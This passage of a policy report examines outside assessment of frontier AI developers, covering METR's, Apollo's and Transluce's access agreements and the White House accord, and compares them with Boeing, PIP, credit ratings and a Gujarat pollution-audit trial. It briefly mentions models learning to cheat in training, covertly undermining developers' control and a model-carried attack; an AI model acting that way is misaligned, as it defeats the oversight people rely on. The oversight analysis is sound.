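This seems close to AAL-2, at least in what METR can see. The bank comparison is much weaker on power, because a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR is there by invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

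Gyges got the evidence from METR's own disclosure, for which METR deserves some credit. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those who do live in the same city and have worked together, so a panel that applied the accountants' rule strictly might struggle to find members. If the panel ignored the rule, members would end up assessing their friends, so it would at least need to publish members' personal ties and keep those with the closest ties off the relevant cases.

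### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise on September 12. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 gave its assessors considerably less than he had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's.

| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
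| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company | Anthropic may require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only one training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Cannot freely publish what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
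| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, which can also teach the model to cheat. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, test copies of the model saved at different stages, and read records of what the model did. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would examine the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

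Apollo's investigation is broader. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

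The rules about conversations are stricter. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. An engineer without approval therefore cannot privately report that a manager ignored a warning, and many would say nothing instead. Even if an approved employee tells Apollo about the warning, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing.

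Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff can point out what an assessor has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Standards are indeed lacking, but OpenAI did not need them to give assessors the access Altman had promised.

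Transluce describes the terms of its access to OpenAI in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered. It takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

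Transluce can study an unreleased model but cannot publish results about it. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, this restriction keeps some of the most important findings from the public. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to it. The committee could act on the findings, which the public could not, but outsiders would have no way to tell whether it had.

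Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is hardly an independent assessor. Its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be very useful for safety, but a panel that counted it as outside assessment would be mistaking a supplier's work for an independent evaluation.

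Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods, which California's SB 813 leaves to officials. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI chose several organisations, which satisfies one of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, but each has its own subject, so they will have few chances to catch one another's mistakes. The first phase concentrates on how models behave during training and internal use, so it leaves out much of what Brundage and colleagues would audit, including model theft and most misuse by customers.

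### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating covered its models as of July 15.

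METR reviewed that part of the report in October, before the new access arrangement applied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much worse, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

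The assessor thought the models were probably safe, so a panel that relied on that judgment would have granted the certificate, but one that put the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil recommend, would have refused it. Refusing is better when other people will rely on the certificate. If risk is low mainly because the models are weak, the reassurance no longer applies once the company builds a stronger one, and the company will then need the evidence it did not have in August.

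Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It asked for no redactions, and METR made small changes to wording and method after hearing the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions. The release of this critical review is limited evidence of independence, because outsiders see only the reviews that a developer doesn't veto, and this one supported the company on the main question.

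Jurkovic and colleagues read a private version of the document, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But because their private access was limited to the document, they could not search for failures that Anthropic had missed or left out of both versions.

METR had seen a similar problem earlier in the year. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and crude questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it otherwise.

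In November, METR reviewed the same risk with much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Its private report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could hardly have guessed how close to two Anthropic thought the factor was.

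This time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

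The October review was therefore published in full under terms that allowed a veto, while the November assessment lost much of its evidence. This is probably because deeper access turns up more secrets, whereas an assessor who has read only a company's own report has little to redact. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing, but it could not appeal to anyone who might restore it. A panel with real access will constantly face this problem, so it should have someone outside the company, perhaps at a government agency, who can read the full version and decide whether each cut is justified.

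METR has now accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in three reviews and criticised the evidence in each. A competent assessor could reach these results if the models really were low-risk, but so could an assessor willing to criticise a company's methods but reluctant to call its product dangerous. Nobody can tell which kind of assessor METR is until it examines a model it thinks the company should not be using. The October and November reviews also appeared more than three months after the date Anthropic's ratings applied to, so a finding against a model might arrive after the company had moved on to another.

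### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI supplied help worth about $400,000 for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which raises a different question, about financial independence. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR otherwise relies on donations.

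The credits seem unlikely to buy a favourable verdict, because METR could not pay salaries with them and they presumably cost OpenAI less than their list price. The more realistic danger is that OpenAI could limit the inquiry. Investigators who need a company's model to get through a large volume of records have to stop when the credits run out, and the company can give fewer next time. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators warn against operational as well as financial dependence, and this arrangement comes close to the operational kind.

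The model METR used was related to the ones that carried out the attack, so it might also miss behaviour it shares with them or classify it as acceptable. METR could guard against this by having another company's model review a sample of the records and having people review a second sample. A panel with its own budget could buy computing from a developer that was not under investigation, but there are so few frontier developers that it would soon be buying from one it had investigated the year before.

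The companies have had less control over some of METR's work than these cases suggest. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR needed their approval to disclose confidential facts, but the report itself did not need their approval. METR found that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Because four companies took part, any one that refused would also have stood out.

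### The White House accord

All four of those companies, along with Nvidia and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on September 29, 2026. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. The accord is voluntary and originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to several with the government's AI task force, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

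| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have its independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

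The auditor has no deadline, and each company writes the standards for its own controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company meets its own minimum standards without asking whether they are high enough. In 2024, the Certification Working Group had the same worry about draft AI standards.

The accord also doesn't say who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the biggest risks, and customers could mistake the result for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications. Her examples are still convincing,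 because the agreements at OpenAI already range from METR's inquiry to Goodfire's technical help.

OpenAI says its four agreements are a way of keeping its promise under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Anthropic is working with METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It gives Accenture and SecureBio less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its role would at least need a close look under the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against evaluators having other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic has also held early talks with Hugging Face, which has first-hand experience of what can go wrong.

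Accounting firms may be the next outside auditors to work inside AI companies. According to Desai, the American accountants' professional body now offers a joint product with AIUC, an AI insurance company. It pairs the standard examination of a firm's data controls with a certificate for AI agents, and includes new technical tests every quarter. The product is for companies that sell or use agents, and doesn't establish whether a frontier model is safe to build. But it combines people who can check a company's records with people who can attack a model, and few auditors are good at both.

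The accord imposes no penalty on a company whose auditor reports a serious problem. The company's internal team is supposed to deal with the problem while the board committee monitors its work. If the company hires its auditor on December 31, the committee will probably hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything.

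## What happened when firms chose, paid or employed their own certifiers

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. Companies in other industries have had similar arrangements for decades. Boeing employed the engineers who certified much of its 737 MAX airliner on the US government's behalf. PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants, chose and paid the firm that certified them, and banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. All three cases ended badly, but they are a biased sample, because people rarely investigate a certificate that turns out to be right. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence, from a randomised trial of what happened when factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors.

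| | Boeing 737 MAX | PIP implants | Mortgage bonds before 2008 | Gujarat trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Boeing employees acting for the government | TÜV Rheinland, a private certifier | Private rating agencies | Private audit firms |
| Who picks them | Boeing | PIP | The bank selling the bond | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays them | Boeing | PIP | The bank selling the bond | A central fund |
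| What they inspect | Designs, tests and safety analyses | The design file and quality system | Mostly data from the bank | Air and water pollution |
| What a bad finding can lead to | No approval to fly | No sales in the EU | Fewer buyers and higher interest | Warnings, closure or loss of electricity |

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before anyone can sell it in the United States. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in industry do part of the work. It used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt directly with an FAA contact. In 2005 it created a programme that let companies appoint and manage these representatives.

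Boeing paid the salaries of about 1,500 certifiers, who answered to Boeing supervisors and usually had to go through other Boeing staff to raise a concern with the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's aircraft.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how far the agency departed from this. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

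The delegated work included safety documents for new software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on two nearly new aircraft. They crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

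Some of the representatives had known about the weaknesses. In 2013 one of them agreed to play down the fact that MCAS was a new function, because Boeing feared that a new function would require more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, which later played a central part in both crashes. The committee found no evidence that the representatives told the FAA about either matter, and no rule required them to.

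Boeing surveyed its representatives that year. Of those who replied, 39% had felt "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A separate review by aviation authorities from several countries concluded that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. The review's agreement with the House report matters because the House report came from one party's staff.

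More government engineers would not have solved every problem, because FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable in the MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the agency's aviation safety staff took part.

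In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff also warned against a plan that they said would cut FAA engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. The agency would rely more on audits after certification, which the unions thought were unlikely to find an unsafe design before passengers were flying on it.

### The case for delegation

People who design an aircraft know it better than a visiting inspector does, so aviation authorities around the world use manufacturers' staff to help certify designs. Delegation also lets a regulator spend its time on the riskiest parts of a design. Without it, either the FAA would need far more engineers, or manufacturers would wait much longer for approval, including for changes that make an aircraft safer.

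US airlines also had an impressive safety record, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 on more than 10 million flights a year. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA said that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Good Morning America reported that the agency's head, Stephen Dickson, rejected the idea that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

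This record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but weaker evidence that delegation makes flying safer, because pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and decades of crash investigations also contribute. The figure for US airlines also leaves out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft, which the FAA had certified. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, replied that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported.

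Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the engineers whom makers of large aircraft appoint to act on the agency's behalf, and assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers may not stop these engineers from speaking to the FAA, and interference by managers can lead to fines. If a system can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, companies must disclose how it works and how it could fail. Before the FAA delegates the decision on whether a critical design feature complies, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

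An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with its representatives, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. The FAA can also take work back, as it did in 2019 when it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It let Boeing resume in September 2025, but only in alternate weeks.

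An AI panel will face the same temptation to delegate, since a developer's own staff know its models best. It could reasonably let them run standard benchmarks and then repeat some of the tests. But certifying a frontier model is much less routine than certifying an aircraft, because each model may have new abilities, and AI has no comparable safety record to justify trusting the developer. The rules about communication are easier to apply to AI. OpenAI's limits on Apollo's conversations with staff create much the same barrier as the one between Boeing's representatives and the FAA. A panel should insist on private conversations with any employee, and on a duty to report dangers that the tests did not cover.

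### PIP and the certifier that announced its visits

A manufacturer that wants to sell a high-risk medical device in the European Union hires a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to check devices against EU law. Most notified bodies are private. The manufacturer chooses one, in its own country or another, and pays its fees.

PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland in the late 1990s. TÜV checked PIP's quality system and later its implant design file, which described an approved medical silicone. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It did not test finished implants or compare PIP's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants the company made.

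PIP was filling most of the implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Its staff hid the evidence before TÜV arrived. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

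PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV instead. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it and that its job had never included testing the implants. One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps to investigate if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim compensation.

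Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. French courts reached conflicting decisions for almost a decade, until the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent and was liable to many of the women who had sued. Courts in neighbouring countries thus reached different results on the same certificate, so countries that plan to rely on an AI panel's certificates should agree in advance on who can sue it and where.

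The EU began to tighten the system in 2013, when the European Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples. A regulation that took effect in 2021 requires unannounced visits at least once every five years, in addition to yearly inspections. National authorities now assess notified bodies jointly with experts from other countries and the Commission. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals. As a rule, a lead auditor may not inspect the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

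Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The stricter rules also reduced the supply of certifiers. Only about 20 notified bodies had approval under the new regulation when it took effect. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly to avoid device shortages. AI has even fewer qualified assessors, so if a law made certification compulsory before there were enough of them, it would probably lead to similar extensions.

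Surprise checks should be easier for AI than for implants in one respect. An assessor can buy access to a model as an ordinary customer and rerun some of the certification tests to see whether the company is selling the model it submitted. For models that a company uses only internally, a panel would have to arrive unannounced and check the company's computing records, much as TÜV could have checked PIP's silicone purchases.

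### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings. Moody's then began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie later compared bonds that both agencies had rated. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged the companies, and the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

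The conflict grew before 2008, when a few banks brought the agencies a steady flow of mortgage bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of those were later downgraded.

The downgrades alone do not prove that fees distorted the ratings, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate bias from honest error. Griffin and Tang found that at one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities were more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared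 ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work upfront, so that a bank could no longer avoid paying by taking its bond elsewhere. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then created an office at the SEC to examine every registered rating agency each year. The act also required rating agencies to strengthen their internal controls and disclose more about their past accuracy, and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. This last change mattered because many investors had been legally obliged to hold highly rated bonds, and so wanted a high rating even if they doubted it. A law that requires an AI certificate could similarly create demand for certificates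 that are easy to get.

The most ambitious reform of credit ratings was a proposed board that would assign agencies to rate new mortgage bonds and similar products. The Senate voted 64–35 for it in May 2010, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board. Issuers still choose and pay most raters. Greater exposure to lawsuits and penalties may also have made the agencies defensive. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that corporate bond ratings became lower after Dodd-Frank and gave more false warnings, without becoming more informative. An AI assessor that feared lawsuits might similarly fail safe models.

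Frontier AI resembles the mortgage bond market more than the ordinary corporate bond market, because a few clients would provide most of a certifier's income and, unlike FINRA's members, could switch to another certifier.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits since 1996. The written rules for auditors appeared strict. Each audit team had to include four people with relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year and could lose its certificate for a false report. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

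But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers, working with the state's pollution regulator, randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

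- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

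Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
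|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported passing results 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

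The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

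The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator acted on pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

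### What the trial can and cannot prove

The trial gives strong evidence that the four changes together made these auditors more honest. It cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. For example, it does not support a claim that central funding for AI assessors would by itself reduce false passes by 80%.

Two results offer clues about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the jump. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

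Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets higher pay but no checks can simply keep the money. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements, and back-checks are weaker when the auditor still needs the plant to rehire it. This reasoning is convincing, but it comes from economic theory, not from the trial's results.

The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers might eventually start to collude. In each year, about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no audit, and the new rules did not clearly change this. Even good auditors cannot report on a company that stays out of the system, which is another reason to make AI assessment mandatory.

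Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015 and cited the trial in its new scheme, according to 3ie, which helped fund the research. Software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed price, so neither the plant nor an official can choose a lenient one.

India's national government followed with its own audit rules in August 2025. These also assign auditors at random, and they bar auditors with family, financial or previous consulting ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for letting a government officer's report prevail when the officer and an auditor disagree, and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. An official could therefore overrule an honest auditor's findings,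 and the public might never know. At the end of 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency that would run the system.

### Few assessors and few developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and hundreds of similar plants. Frontier AI has about half a dozen leading developers, and perhaps as few organisations that can assess them thoroughly. Random assignment among so few assessors would be fairly predictable, and it might match a specialist in biological weapons with a review of a company's network security. A public office could instead assign assessors by skill and exclude those with conflicts of interest. The most important thing is that the developer cannot choose or dismiss its assessors.

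Central payment is the measure best suited to AI certification, because it works with any number of firms. A pooled fund of the kind Anthropic supports would need a compulsory levy and would have to pay assessors enough to do the work properly.

Back-checks of AI audits would need a different design, because repeating 20% of the audits of six developers would mean about one a year, and most assessors would never face a check. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would be better. The second team would also need the same model and test conditions. Pollution auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same standard methods, but AI assessors do not yet have many standard methods.

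Paying AI assessors for accuracy is therefore risky. If their pay depended on matching a second team's findings, they might avoid unusual tests and miss a danger that only one team would have thought to look for. Bonuses make more sense where the office knows the right answer, such as when it has planted a flaw in a model.

Frequent rotation could also do harm, because an assessor may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models and would have to start again with each new company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need to learn a client's business. A fixed term of about three years, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, would give an assessor time to learn without giving them a reason to please the developer.

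They also think a market with few auditors may encourage better work, because each auditor has a valuable reputation to protect. But they warn that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without government oversight. The rating agencies were well known and had decades of experience when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage bonds.

Even when assessors are honest, a developer needs a reason to act on their findings. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because their regulator could cut off their electricity. The White House accord gives nobody comparable power over an AI company.

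## How FATF and ICAO assess countries

A poor assessment from either of two international organisations can hurt a country economically, although no international body can cut off a country's electricity as Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and lists the countries that fall short, and banks then treat those countries with more caution. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation, and other governments can restrict flights when the results are bad. The United States also rates foreign aviation authorities itself, based on ICAO's standards.

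These are the closest existing models for jurisdictional certification, because they judge a country's laws and regulators instead of its banks or airlines one by one. Governments dominate all three:

| | FATF | ICAO | US aviation ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Five or six experts, mostly government officials | ICAO staff and specialists on loan from governments | FAA staff |
| Who appoints them | FATF's president, from volunteers that members offer | ICAO | The FAA |
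| Who pays | Member governments | Member governments | The US government |
| What they may inspect | Laws, statistics, public agencies and, through interviews, private firms | Laws, the regulator's records and staff, some airlines and airports | The regulator's rules, records and staff |
| What a bad finding can lead to | A public list, and more caution from banks | A repair plan, or a public warning | No new flights to the United States |

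### A FATF mutual evaluation

The G7 group of large democracies set up FATF in 1989. FATF has 40 members, including China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, according to Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, which recommends it as a template for AI. Regional partner bodies apply the same rules elsewhere, so the network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2025).

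FATF members evaluate one another, so FATF calls the process a mutual evaluation. The current rules, which FATF (2022) last amended in June 2026, set a six-year cycle and give each country three years after its evaluation to fix the problems found. The October 2024 edition of FATF's procedures describes the steps in detail (FATF, 2024).

A FATF assessment team needs at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Most assessors work for member governments, for example as bank supervisors or prosecutors. They must pass a training course and disclose conflicts of interest. Every member must do a share of this work, and any member that has lent too few people by June 2031 will have to pay a charge. An AI panel could use a similar rule to get reluctant governments to lend engineers.

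The team assesses a country's technical compliance and its effectiveness. Technical compliance means having the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 recommendations require. Effectiveness means that those laws and institutions work, which assessors judge against 11 outcomes. If a country had an excellent law that makes companies reveal their real owners, but its police never managed to identify those owners, it would do well on compliance and badly on effectiveness. The country must prove that its system works. An AI developer would also carry the burden of proof under Miotti and Wasil's approach.

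Preparation for a FATF assessment starts at least 18 months before the final decision. Seven months before the assessors visit, the country submits information about its laws and risks. FATF also asks other governments how helpful the country has been with their investigations, which gives the assessors evidence from outside the country.

The visit usually lasts 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings. The country lends the team an office and has to keep listening devices out of the meetings. Assessors count a law only if it is in force by the end of the visit.

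Private firms take part as witnesses. Assessors interview banks and other businesses that criminals might use to hide money, and they can ask officials to leave the room if a banker might not speak freely in front of them. Apollo has no equivalent right at OpenAI, where it cannot talk privately with staff outside an approved list.

The country can comment on two drafts of the report and argue its case at a meeting with the assessors. Three outside reviewers check the report's quality and its consistency with earlier reports, but they cannot change it. At least 29 weeks after the visit, the report goes to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members. The plenary normally spends three to four hours on each country and concentrates on about five disputed points. It can change the text only by consensus, so a country that wants a better rating has to persuade even its critics.

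### The grey and black lists

A country with poor results enters a separate review process. In the October 2024 edition of the procedures, any one of these results is enough:

- one of the two lowest compliance ratings on at least 15 recommendations
- one of those ratings on at least three of six core recommendations, which include making money laundering a crime and reporting suspicious transactions
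- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes

The country normally gets a year to make improvements before FATF takes any public action. If serious problems remain, FATF and the country agree on a list of reforms with deadlines. Once a senior politician has committed to the reforms, FATF adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list.

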